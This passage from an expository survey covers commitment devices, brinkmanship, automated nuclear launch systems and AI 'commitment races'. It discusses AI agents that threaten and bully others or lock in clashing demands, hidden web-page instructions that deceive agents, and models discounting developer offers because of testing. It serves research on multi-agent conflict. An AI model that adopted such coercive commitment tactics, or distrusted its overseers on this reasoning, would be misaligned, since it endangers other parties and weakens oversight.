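AI agents are not legal entities, so a legal contract binds the agent's owner, and the other party needs to know whom it could sue. Chan and colleagues compare identifying the person or company behind an agent to putting a licence plate on a car. The owner's name doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it in a dispute.

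If a contract binds an agent's owner, the other party can read it and investigate whether the owner could pay damages. The owner can still break the contract and pay damages, or both sides can agree to cancel it. The main weakness is the cost of going to court. If suing costs 500, the law alone won't make a promise to pay 200 credible. Agents may make many agreements of that size with strangers in other countries. Chan and colleagues leave open which agreements between agents the law should enforce.

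Legal commitments can depend on one another, much as Tennenholtz's programs do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which American states commit to give all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. The commitment takes effect only if enough states join. Each state can read the others' laws, but any state's legislature can repeal its law.

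Reputation can back a commitment without a court. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes it as an asset that a party can put up as collateral when dealing with someone it may never meet again. Others can check the party's record, but the party can still break its word if it is willing to lose future business. Reputation works badly for anonymous agents, because an owner can abandon a bad record and start again under a new name. An agent's record may also stop being informative if its owner updates the underlying model. Copies of one model could in principle share a reputation, but Chan and colleagues point out that they may behave differently for different users.

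Escrow services, smart contracts and courts existed before AI agents, and Chan and colleagues suggest that many commitment devices for agents could simply be interfaces to them. Systems designed for agents are less advanced. Google's A2A protocol lets agents from different organisations exchange messages, but Chan and colleagues still list a way to signal or carry out commitments in such protocols as a research topic. They also propose tools for reversing an agent's actions after a mistake. These tools would conflict with commitment devices wherever both apply, because a recipient shouldn't rely on a payment that the payer can reverse.

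### When the recipient is an AI

All these checks assume the recipient can examine the evidence for itself. A person who doubts a letter from a bank can phone the bank or go there, but an AI model has only the text, images and tool results that somebody passes to it, often the company that made it. Suppose the company tells the model it has put $1 million in escrow for a cause the model favours, and will release the money if the model does a certain task honestly. The model may be able to open a web page showing the account, but the company could have faked the page.

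Cryptography only partly solves this. A model with the bank's public key could check a signature that the company couldn't forge. But the model gets the key from its training or its inputs, which the company controls. It might also check the signature with a tool whose output the company can change. A statement from attested hardware raises the same doubt because it reaches the model in the same way. And if the model doesn't remember earlier conversations, it can't learn from experience whether the company keeps its promises.

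Developers also test models in invented situations, which gives a model reason to doubt even an honest offer. Suppose a company makes an offer in 99 tests for every time it makes the same offer sincerely. A model that can't distinguish the tests from the sincere offer should put the chance that any given offer is real at 1%. If accepting leaves the model worse off by 1 unit, whether or not the offer is real, the promised reward has to be worth more than 100 units to justify accepting. Threats weaken in the same proportion, so a real threat to do 100 units of harm amounts to an expected harm of only 1 unit.

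Disbelieving every report of a commitment protects an AI agent against bluffs but makes real commitments more dangerous. The agent is like a driver in Chicken who doesn't see the other driver throw out the steering wheel and so doesn't know to swerve.

Outsiders can deceive an agent too. Chan and colleagues warn that imperceptible changes to a web page could hide instructions to an agent, and someone could plant false evidence of a commitment in a similar way. The owner usually wants his agent to know the truth, so he can help by checking the evidence separately. But this doesn't help when the owner is the one making a promise to the agent. The agent would then need evidence from somebody whose messages the owner can't alter, and it would need some way to know that he can't alter them. A company might do better to keep its promises to its current models publicly, so that later models learn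 from many independent sources in their training data that it kept them, although the company would still choose that data.

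## Brinkmanship and threats that leave the outcome to chance

A threatener who can't convince the other side that he would deliberately cause a disaster can still put pressure on them by making one more likely. In *brinkmanship*, he raises a shared risk step by step and hopes that the other side gives way before the disaster happens.

Schelling explained brinkmanship with two climbers roped together. If one threatens to jump unless he gets what he wants, the other won't believe him, because he would die too. Standing at the edge of a cliff doesn't make the threat credible as long as the ground is firm and jumping is still his choice. Schelling's brink is a curved slope that gets steeper toward the chasm. A climber who walks down it may slip despite his best efforts and drag his partner with him, and neither can tell exactly how great the risk is. To take the threat seriously, his partner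 only has to believe that he might slip.

Between governments, the risk of losing control comes from false alarms, panic, misread intentions and officers acting on delegated authority. Schelling added that even an orderly government is unpredictable in a crisis, when a decision may depend on who happens to be present. To raise the risk, a government has to do something that makes everyone less sure of keeping control, such as bringing a new kind of weapon into a small war. Just announcing that it was 2% ready for war yesterday and is 7% ready today doesn't raise the risk.

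A threat that creates only a risk of war is less dangerous when it fails than a full commitment to war. Suppose that the target has lost control of its own forces and couldn't comply even if it wanted to. A government that has bound itself to all-out war must now fight it, while one that has created a 5% risk of war still has a 95% chance of avoiding it. The threat can also be used again. A leader who backs down from a firm threat shows that he was bluffing, but avoiding war once gives the target no reason to think the same risk will be smaller next time.

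### How much risk is worth running

The payoffs from Chicken show how far a player should be willing to go. Yielding while the other driver holds on gives −1, winning gives 1 and a crash gives −10. Suppose that driver A can win by accepting a crash with probability *r*. Holding on is then worth

(1 − *r*) × 1 + *r* × (−10) = 1 − 11*r*,

which is better than −1 as long as *r* is below 2/11, or about 18%. This is A's *critical risk*. The general formula is

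(win − yield)/(win − disaster).

A worse disaster lowers the critical risk. If a crash gave A a payoff of −100 instead of −10, A should accept a risk of at most 2/101, or about 2%.

In a crisis, the risk builds up over several rounds. If each round carries a 3% chance of a crash, the chance of a crash within five rounds is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. It rises to 17% after six rounds and 19% after seven, and 19% is more than A should accept. So if A expects B to hold out for seven rounds, A should yield at the start.

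But after six rounds without a crash, A has already survived the 17% risk and only has to decide whether to risk another 3%. A crash would leave A 9 worse off than yielding, so one more round carries an expected loss of 0.03 × 9 = 0.27. If B gives way in that round, A ends up 2 better off than by yielding. Another round is worthwhile if A thinks B is at least 14% likely to give way in it. B can reason in the same way. If both keep doing so for twenty rounds, the total risk reaches 46%, far more than either would have accepted at the start.

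### When neither side knows how far the other will go

Robert Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990) models a crisis as a kind of auction in which states bid by accepting more risk. Each state has a limit on the risk it will accept. Powell calls this critical risk the state's resolve, and only the state itself knows it. If both sides knew whose resolve was lower, the less resolved state would give way at once, because holding out would only expose it to danger before it lost anyway. Crises continue because each side hopes the other is less resolved.

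In a simplified example, A has a critical risk of 18% and can take one step that has a 10% chance of causing a crash. A doesn't know whether B's critical risk is 5% or 30%. If it is 5%, B gives way after A's step, because responding with a similar step would be too dangerous. If it is 30%, B holds on and A gives up. A crash would leave A 9 worse off than yielding immediately, so the step's expected loss is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. A gains 2 if there is no crash and B gives way, so the expected gain is 1.8 (0.9 × 2) times the probability that B's critical risk is 5%. A should therefore take the step if that probability is at least 50%.

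If A puts that chance at 60% and is wrong, both sides run a 10% risk of disaster and A still loses. If A puts it at 40%, A yields at once, even if B would have given way. So the more resolved side doesn't always win, which is also true in Powell's model. Pauly and McDermott attribute part of the uncertainty to the leaders, who differ in risk tolerance and emotional self-control and can't be sure what the other is thinking or feeling.

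An aggressor may want payments instead of a single concession. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2004, journal version 2008) study an aggressor that threatens war when neither side can commit to anything. They find that a steady stream of payments buys peace more effectively than a lump sum. Suppose that the aggressor would gain 40 from a war. A single payment of 50 doesn't protect the target, because the aggressor can take the money and then attack. If the target instead pays 5 a month for as long as there is peace, and the aggressor values the whole stream at 50, attacking would mean giving up 50 to gain 40. In their model, such a peace can last even if the payments make the aggressor stronger, although it may break down if the parties dislike risk.

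Brinkmanship helps an aggressor that would lose from a war. Schwarz and Sonin find that an aggressor's bargaining power rises dramatically if it can make probabilistic threats, for example by taking an action that might lead to war. Suppose that the aggressor would lose 20 from a war and the target would lose 100. The target can ignore a threat to start one deliberately. But if the aggressor takes a step with a 5% chance of war, it loses only 1 on average, while the target loses 5. If the aggressor expects the target to pay 3 to prevent a second step, taking the first is worthwhile. The target expects this, so it does better to pay 3 at the outset. The threat fails if the aggressor expects the target never to pay, because it would then be risking war for no gain.

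Brinkmanship depends on crises being able to slip out of control. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) put numbers into a model of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis and got results suggesting that it came very close to the brink. But a contribution to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, a discussion among security scholars, notes that brinkmanship assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. If leaders nearly always keep control, escalating adds little risk and the other side has little to fear. Nobody can measure the risk directly, since no crisis between nuclear powers has ended in nuclear war. In Schram's model in *Nuclear Brinkmanship Through Conventional Conflict*, the risk of nuclear war depends on how long a conventional war lasts, and a stronger army can either raise or lower that risk.

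### What automation adds

Schelling imagined an ideal machine for brinkmanship, a small black box with a roulette wheel inside that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. Its owner shows the Russians that the box will keep running until they meet his demands, and that he can't stop it.

The daily risk has to be small, because the danger begins as soon as the owner starts the box. If the Russians need ten days to comply, a risk of 1% a day adds up to about 10%, even if they begin complying immediately. At 10% a day the total is 65%, and the owner would be foolish to start the box.

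Schelling noted that such a tactic may be less risky the more automatic it is. If the owner could switch the box off, the Russians might wait to see whether he lost his nerve, and each week of waiting at 1% a day would carry about a 7% risk of war. If he can't switch it off, they have no such reason to wait. The owner therefore has another reason to give up an override, provided that the Russians believe him and can comply. If they can't comply, the box has a 63% chance of starting a war within 100 days.

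An automated weapon could serve as a crude version of this box. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that other ways of raising nuclear risk, such as putting missiles on hair-trigger alert or letting junior officers order a launch, still require a person to decide to launch, unless a machine malfunctions. An automated launch system could start a war without that decision, so the other side has more reason to believe the risk is real.

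However, a machine's mistakes give its owner leverage only if the target can make them less likely by yielding. Suppose an automated system has a 1% chance per week of starting a war during a dispute and a 0.9% chance when relations are calm. Yielding would reduce the weekly risk by only 0.1 percentage points, so the system would seriously endanger both sides while giving its owner little leverage.

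Machines also leave governments less time to back down. Suppose a government needs two hours to decide to yield and pass on the order. If the two sides take one step a day, each carrying a 3% risk, those two hours add at most 3% to the risk. If their machines take a step every ten minutes, they take twelve in that time, and the added risk is 31%. That is above the critical risk of 18%, so neither side should have started. Faster steps would not raise the risk if each one were correspondingly less dangerous, but a government may not know how quickly the other side's system will respond until the exchange has begun.

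In the "flash crash" of 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion within minutes. Schwartz and Horowitz blame automated trading systems, while Hammond and colleagues cite later research that found the algorithms contributed to the crash but didn't cause it. The market recovered, but Schwartz and Horowitz observe that nobody could fully repair the damage from even one nuclear weapon.

### Better warning, and too much trust in it

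Automation might also make crises safer. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument that AI could search large amounts of data for signs of an attack, with fewer false alarms and missed attacks than current warning systems. Earlier detection would give leaders more time to think, which matters because hypersonic missiles and other new weapons reduce the time they have. Lowther and McGiffin went further in 2019, arguing that the United States may need an automated system for responding to a nuclear attack. Cox and Williams see benefits in using AI for other parts of nuclear deterrence but want a person to make every decision to use nuclear weapons.

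Better warning can be justified without automating the launch. If anything, reliable warning undermines brinkmanship, because a threat that relies on the risk of an accident gets weaker as accidents become less likely. A government that wants a calmer crisis should welcome this, but one that relies on frightening its opponent may not.

The benefit also depends on how people respond to a more accurate machine. Suppose an old warning system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and its operators act on one false alarm in 1,000. They then make a fatal mistake on one day in a million. A new system gives a false alarm on only one day in 100,000, but its operators trust it so much that they act on one false alarm in five. They now make a fatal mistake on one day in 500,000, so the danger has doubled even though false alarms are a hundred times rarer. Researchers call such excessive trust *automation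 bias*.

Excessive trust contributed to the case mentioned earlier, in which a US Patriot missile defence system shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait in 2003, although the system's operators had a minute to override it. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and had received no reply to the electronic signal it used to identify friendly aircraft.

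A British military inquiry found that the operators' training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and that the system would probably have reclassified the plane if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. But waiting also seemed dangerous to them, since a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them. They could have overridden the system, but they had to decide before evidence of its mistake arrived.

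The Patriot case shows how a person with a veto can still be part of the "chance" in a crisis. If a similar mistake had destroyed a rival's plane during a standoff, the rival might have taken it for a deliberate step toward war. The case is not evidence that automation makes threats more credible, because nobody was using the Patriot to threaten Britain.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter to survive a *decapitating strike*, an attack that kills a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how Perimeter fitted into Soviet procedure. In peacetime, the missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the leaders would hold a conference call and could send a preliminary command, which opened the channels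 for a launch order but did not order a launch. The leaders would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to retaliate.

The false alarm of 1983 was therefore still several stages away from a launch when Stanislav Petrov dismissed it. Podvig also writes that Petrov reported his assessment to a higher command centre, while Schwartz and Horowitz say that he didn't pass the warning up the chain of command.

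Perimeter was a backup for the final stage. Its command missiles would fly across the country and radio the launch order directly to missiles in their silos. The preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to give that order. The post first had to confirm that nuclear explosions had occurred and that it had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. Accounts differ on whether a person then had to decide. Hammond and colleagues describe an automatic system, while Schwartz and Horowitz describe an official in a bunker making the decision.

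*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), an early public account, described the system as close to fully automated. It drew on interviews with US officials and with Russians who had designed and operated the system. Blair described an exercise on 13 November 1984 in which the General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to a communications rocket, which took off and relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan. That missile then flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. Blair wrote that in a real war, a small team at the station would carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest would be "totally automated".

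The evidence against a fully automatic launch is stronger. In 1985, the year after the exercise, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party Central Committee's department for military industry, complained in an internal document that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". He is unlikely to have asked for a system that the country already had. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), which published the passage, states that the Soviet Union never built such a system. Podvig, who works for the same project, concludes from the documents that the idea had too little support among Soviet leaders and that the command system never operated in this way.

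Blair's account fits these documents more easily if one separates the decision to launch from its execution. The exercise showed that an order could reach a missile without passing through local crews, but not that a machine could issue the order. Even in Blair's account, the General Staff had to activate the radio station and a team had to be present. An interview with Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee adviser, suggests the same distinction. According to Rijmenants (2010), Kataev described the "Dead Hand" as one of two ways to trigger the command missiles, so the name may not refer to the whole system.

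Schwartz and Horowitz's version is therefore better supported. They rely on a magazine report by Thompson (2009), whose sources included Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer. Yarynich had also given Blair key details, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), so their account and Blair's aren't fully independent. But Podvig writes that nobody knows how much autonomy the operators of the reserve post had. An officer with strict orders to launch whenever the conditions were met might have added little judgement of his own. The system may also have changed since. According to a Russian news report translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, Russia has modernised it.

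The Soviet Union didn't tell the United States about Perimeter. Thompson found no evidence that senior officials in the Reagan administration knew of it, and George Shultz, who was secretary of state for most of that period, had never heard of it. Even the lead Soviet arms negotiator said nobody had told him. American intelligence tracked the missiles in the 1984 exercise, but the test seemed unremarkable. Yarynich called the secrecy "utter stupidity". Like the hidden machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, Perimeter couldn't deter the Americans if they didn't know about it, although they might have expected some Soviet missiles to survive an attack and be launched in retaliation anyway.

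A secret system can still make its owner less likely to start a war by mistake, because leaders who expect retaliation even if they are killed have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Podvig writes that Soviet procedures let leaders wait for positive confirmation of an attack, and that they were not under pressure to launch their missiles before losing them. Perimeter supported this by giving a launch order another way to get through. In this respect, its purpose was the opposite of brinkmanship. The designers of the Soviet command system wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

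Belyakov's proposal was closer to brinkmanship. The leadership would have switched on the automatic system during a crisis and told the adversary. Podvig presumes that this would have discouraged a decapitating strike. The Americans might not have believed the warning, since they were sceptical of the Soviet Union's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. If they had believed it, they would have had a strong reason to end the crisis quickly. But until the crisis ended, a sensor error and a broken communications link could have started a nuclear war without anyone deciding to launch.

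## When several parties commit at once

A threat from a machine works best when someone on the other side can still back down. If both sides use machines to make their threats, there may be no one left who can.

Suppose that each of the two drivers in Chicken can, before they start, hand the wheel to a machine that always goes straight. If neither does, they play the ordinary game, which is worth −0.1 to each in the mixed equilibrium. If only A does, and B sees it, B swerves.

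| | B keeps the wheel | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the wheel** | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

From best to worst, each driver's preferences are to be the only one who delegates, for neither to delegate, for only the other to delegate, and for both to delegate. The drivers rank the original game's outcomes in the same order, so the choice to delegate is itself a game of Chicken. If they choose simultaneously and at random, each delegates about 11% of the time in equilibrium. This doubles the overall chance of a crash from 1% to 2% and each driver's average loss from 0.1 to 0.2.

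In the earlier market example, an owner did better by rewarding a manager for sales, whatever the rival owner did. In Chicken, however, delegating is the worst reply to a rival who has already delegated.

If the drivers can choose when to delegate, each wants to go first. Suppose B will delegate at a random moment in the next hour unless A delegates first, and news of a delegation takes three minutes to arrive. If A also picks a random moment, there is about a 10% chance that both delegate within three minutes of each other and crash, and A's average payoff is about −1. If A delegates immediately, the chance that B delegates before the news arrives is 5%, and A's average payoff is 0.45. But B can make the same calculation, and if both delegate immediately, they are certain to crash.

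### Demands that add up to too much

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, turned Schelling's ideas about commitment into a formal model of how bargaining breaks down. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, uses a slightly simpler version. Two players announce at the same time what share of a pie they want. If the demands add up to no more than the whole pie, the players get what they asked for and split anything left over. If not, each can stick to his demand or accept what the other has offered. If both stick, they get nothing. Backing down carries a penalty that is either zero or more than the whole pie is worth, and a player learns which only after making his demand.

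Suppose that the pie is worth 100, that each player has a 30% chance of the high cost, which makes it impossible to back down, and that both costs become public after the demands. If both players ask for 50, each gets 50. If A asks for everything instead, there is a 21% chance that A is bound and B isn't, and A gets 100. There is a 70% chance that A is free to back down and take the 50 that B left. In the remaining 9% of cases, both are bound and the pie is lost. A averages 56, so A is tempted to ask for everything. But if B does the same and they split the pie evenly whenever neither is bound, each averages only 45.5, because they still lose the pie 9% of the time.

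Dutta shows that if the chance of being bound is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement. This holds whether the players learn each other's costs or only their own, as in Crawford's model.

The outcome can be much worse if the players commit irrevocably. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), negotiators can do this at a low cost. In one kind of equilibrium, one side commits and takes everything. In the only equilibrium where both sides behave alike, they probably fail to agree.

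Making commitment cheaper can leave both players worse off. Suppose two players are dividing a pie worth 100, and each either pays 5 to commit to taking all of it or waits. If both wait, they split the pie. If only one commits, that player gets all of it, and if both commit, the pie is lost. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits 90% of the time, so they lose the pie 81% of the time and average 5 each after costs. If committing cost 20 instead, each would commit 60% of the time, and they would lose the pie only 36% of the time and average 20 each. This is a concern if software lets agents bind themselves for almost nothing.

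In 2008, Ellingsen and Miettinen assumed that each attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability. Under that assumption, both players demand everything. Dutta thinks the assumption explains much of the pessimism, because it makes a greedy demand as likely to succeed as a modest one. Suppose instead that two players are dividing 100, that either loses 20 by backing down, and that A has demanded 90 and B 60. If B backs down, B gets the 10 that A left but loses 20, so B does better to stick. If A backs down, A gets 40 and loses 20, which still leaves a gain of 20. A therefore backs down, and B, who made the more modest demand, gets 60.

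Dutta finds that two players who face the same cost of backing down never end in disagreement when that cost can take any value in a range and they observe it with a little error. If their costs are independent, disagreement still disappears if high costs are likely enough. An agent that would forfeit a deposit by backing down resembles Dutta's players, while a program that nobody can change is closer to Ellingsen and Miettinen's. This suggests that deposits may be safer than unchangeable programs for binding agents that might commit at the same time.

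People have done better than the theory predicts in at least one laboratory experiment. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 participants in Germany bargain over €12 in variants of the ultimatum game. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In one variant, both players could first commit, simultaneously, to a minimum share. In theory, the proposer had nothing to gain by committing, since he could wait and adjust his offer, and the responder should have committed to €10. Instead, nearly all players in both roles came to commit to €5 or €6. By the last of 16 rounds, agreement was about 26 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary ultimatum game.

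These players had an obvious even split to aim for and sixteen rounds to learn, each with a new partner, whereas two governments in a border dispute may have no obvious split and no such chance to learn. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a less reassuring experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which responders made much the same commitments whether or not they knew that the proposer had committed, so the risk of a clash didn't seem to influence them.

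### The commitment race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could bind themselves too early and end up in disastrous conflicts. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some agents choose actions purely by their expected consequences. They don't care how a situation arose, for example whether somebody created it by behaving badly. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than usual.
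2. Such an agent is a bully. It threatens anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate.
3. It is also a coward. It gives in to a credible threat unless doing so would damage its reputation too much.
4. An agent of this kind therefore adapts to any commitment it learns about, and whoever commits first can largely control it.
5. Each agent then wants to commit as soon as possible, before it has thought carefully about what it is committing to.
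6. Commitments made in this way may be incompatible, and agents that can't undo them may be stuck with a result that is terrible for everyone.

In the fourth step, which agent moves "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent that reads its rival's program before deciding has in effect moved second, even if the rival won't act until next year.

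This can give an agent a reason not to look. Suppose B knows that driver A will check whether B still has a steering wheel. B throws the wheel out, A sees this and swerves, and A gets −1. If B knows that A will go straight without looking, throwing out the wheel would only cause a crash, so B keeps it and swerves, and A gets 1. But if B throws out the wheel before learning of A's plan, they crash and A gets −10 instead of the −1 it would have got by looking and swerving. Refusing to look therefore helps only if the other side finds out before it commits, so there is a race here too.

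An agent may also be committed without announcing anything. Some decision theorists favour *updateless* agents, which work out the policy they would have chosen before learning the facts of their situation, and then follow it. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, treats the decision to become updateless as a commitment, though it notes an argument that such agents don't need commitments in the usual sense.

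Suppose an updateless agent initially believes that if it never makes exceptions, 90% of the agents it meets will give it 90 out of 100 and the rest will refuse. It also believes that if it made exceptions for those who refused, everyone would predict this and hold out for 50. The agent expects to average 81 without exceptions, so it adopts that policy. If only 40% actually give in, the policy averages 36, but the agent keeps following it because it judges policies by what it believed at the start.

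Even agents that want to be fair can end up in conflict. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One considers it bullying to ask for more than the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

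Suppose A and B have 100 units of some resource to divide. A can use all 100, but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could use, in this case two thirds, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand about 117 units in total. Each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share, and they go to war.

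Human societies manage to avoid most such fights. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AIs might not. An AI can make a devastating commitment by changing its code, and others may find that commitment easier to believe than a person's promise. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but fortunately couldn't bind herself to do it. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against, and they may care less about reputation if they don't expect to meet other powerful agents who would punish weakness.

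Kokotajlo described his claims as vague and weakly held, and he did not say that disaster was the default outcome. A year later he added that he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who has also worked on decision theory, objected that commitment races happen only between agents that act like idiots when they meet someone who seems committed. His example is an ultimatum game with $10 to divide, in which he considers $5 each fair. If the other player insists on $6, Yudkowsky agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then averages slightly less than $5, so asking for $5 would have been better. The same is true if the other player insists on $9 and Yudkowsky agrees with a probability slightly below 5/9.

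The order of commitment doesn't matter in this example. Yudkowsky was sceptical of any theory in which one rational player gets $9 by moving first and the other can only accept $1. He was especially suspicious if the player who got $9 had done less thinking.

Kokotajlo largely agreed in his reply. Yudkowsky's player isn't a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's narrow sense, because it sometimes turns down $1 when the alternative is nothing. But Kokotajlo worried that people might build AI systems that are consequentialists in that sense, since under standard accounts of rationality a player should make the best reply to whatever the other has done. An AI might also pick up this way of thinking early in its development and commit itself before it is wise enough to know better.

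Yudkowsky's rule earns less than giving in when the other player can't adapt. Against a machine that always demands $9, it averages about $0.56 instead of $1. The rule makes up for this loss if it leads enough other players to be fair. In the $10 game, it breaks even if one in ten players who would have demanded $9 settles for $5 because of it. In Chicken, the same approach means going straight one time in eleven against a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel, which is enough to cancel what that driver gains by doing so. It breaks even only if it leads 45% of such drivers to keep their wheels and swerve too. So the rule works less well when refusing can lead to a disaster.

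The rule also needs a standard of fairness, which it doesn't supply. Even so, it makes disagreements about fairness less destructive. In the example with 100 units, suppose B considers 50 fair and A insists on 67. Under Yudkowsky's rule, B accepts slightly less than 75% of the time, so they fail to agree about one time in four, whereas two rigidly committed parties would never agree. But an opponent could commit to punishing anyone who follows this rule, hoping to make them adopt a standard that favours him. Nothing in the $10 game shows that this opponent would be making a mistake, since he may have had good reason, when he committed, to think that most players would give in.

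Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that a capable agent doesn't have to reward whoever moved first, but not that the agents people build will refuse to do so, or that they will agree on what is fair. Kokotajlo himself became fairly optimistic. In later comments he argued that realistic agents usually start out with some defences against exploitation, as people do, and that bullying is a poor strategy when many others have such defences. The ultimatum game gives this some support, because people often reject small offers even though it costs them money.

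### Commitments with conditions

Agents might avoid a clash by committing to demands that depend on what others have committed to. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Neither can verify the other's commitment until some time after it is made, so both may lock in the demand before they learn that their demands together exceed the whole resource.

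Each AI could instead instruct its successor to accept 40% if the other side has firmly committed to demanding 60%, and to demand 60% otherwise. Suppose two successors with this instruction split the resource equally.

| | B is firm | B is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A is firm** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **A is flexible** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

The flexible instruction protects A from getting nothing, but it gives B a reason to be firm. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise argues that an AI may keep its unconditional demand because it expects others to exploit any willingness to revise it. The table shows another game of Chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each side is firm 20% of the time, so both are firm and get nothing 4% of the time.

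A stricter instruction could have each successor split equally with any agent that has the same instruction and refuse to deal with one that firmly demands 60%, much as Tennenholtz's programs cooperate only with their own copies. An AI that knows about this instruction before it commits gains nothing by being firm. But if it has already committed to 60%, both sides get nothing. The two sides also have to choose the same instruction, which is difficult if they disagree about what counts as an equal split. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore concentrates on *safe Pareto improvements*, changes in how agents bargain that leave every side better off without requiring them to agree on a fair division.

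### A compulsory delay

The proposed Boomerang protocol would give agents time to notice when their commitments clash. Agents would publish their commitments on a shared system that records the time of each, perhaps a blockchain or a system run by an international body. A commitment would become binding only after a fixed delay, and its maker could withdraw it until then. The protocol is named after the image of a steering wheel that flies back to the driver, who has one last chance to catch it.

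Suppose the delay is one minute. Alice commits to going straight one second after the start, and Bob does the same a second later, before seeing her commitment. In ordinary Chicken they would crash. Under the protocol, each has most of a minute to decide whether to withdraw, and submits that decision sealed, so that nobody else can read it until the delay ends. Only Bob may make his decision depend on the other's, because he committed later. He can submit "withdraw if Alice doesn't", and she can submit "don't withdraw". When the system opens the decisions, Alice remains committed and Bob swerves.

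The decisions are sealed so that Alice can't make her commitment credible early and restart the race. Anyone who learns her decision before the delay ends can cancel her commitment, which discourages her from telling Bob. A further rule lets the two negotiate. Bob might offer to pay Alice a little and publicly call her the braver driver if they both stop. She can make her withdrawal depend on his keeping that promise, even though his promise becomes binding after hers.

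Whoever publishes first still has the advantage under the protocol, so agents would have reason to pay for faster connections to the system and to publish demands before thinking about them. But a hasty demand is less dangerous when its maker can withdraw it. In the earlier example, where news of a delegation took three minutes to arrive, a ten-minute delay would let each driver see the other's choice before either was bound.

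New races could also start during the delay. If agents could submit their sealed decisions at any time, submitting one immediately might suggest that the agent didn't intend to withdraw. A possible fix in the proposal is to accept submissions only after part of the delay has passed. An agent could also announce its decision in public and pay a trusted intermediary to seal and submit it. The other side would then believe the announcement but couldn't cancel it. Bob can also still go straight in the hope that Alice will lose her nerve, so the protocol can't guarantee that they avoid a crash.

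The greatest difficulty is probably getting everyone to take part. An agent that commits outside the shared system, by a method that binds immediately, beats one that has to wait. The protocol works only if commitments on the shared system are so much easier to make, or so much more credible, that hardly anyone commits elsewhere.

### Cascades

When more than two parties are involved, one commitment can trigger another. Suppose five states have automated systems that mobilise their forces once enough of the others have mobilised. Two systems react to a single mobilisation, and the other three wait for two, three and four respectively. A false alarm in any state sets off the two most sensitive systems, or the other one if the alarm began in one of them, and the rest follow. If each state has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance that all five mobilise by mistake is about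 5%.

If the two most sensitive systems waited for a second mobilisation, a false alarm would spread only if another occurred in the same crisis. The chance of two false alarms in the same year, whether or not they fell in the same crisis, would be only about 0.1%. Each state could inspect its own system and find nothing alarming, because the danger depends on how the five rules interact.

Linked commitments can also lead to results that almost nobody wants even when every party is rational and no machine makes a mistake. Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer showed this in 2010 for elections in which people vote one after another. Each voter sees the earlier votes and knows what the later voters want, so each vote works as a commitment that later voters respond to. Under many common voting rules, the winner can be an option that nearly every voter ranks last or second to last. That is a worst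 case, and in their simulations, on average, more voters preferred the winner under strategic voting than preferred the winner under honest voting.

The decision rule also affects how much damage a commitment can do in a group. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models negotiators who can declare that they will reject any offer below a certain share, but whose declarations bind only some of the time. If everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium in which the group wastes part of what it could have shared, whereas every equilibrium under majority rule is efficient. A plausible reason is that a majority can leave out a negotiator who has committed to an excessive demand, so negotiators gain little by making one.

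## Whether people yield more to automated threats

People who delegate a threat to a machine expect others to believe it more and yield more often. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested both expectations in three survey experiments about a nuclear crisis. A 2025 preprint of the paper, titled *Out of the Loop*, reports the same main results.

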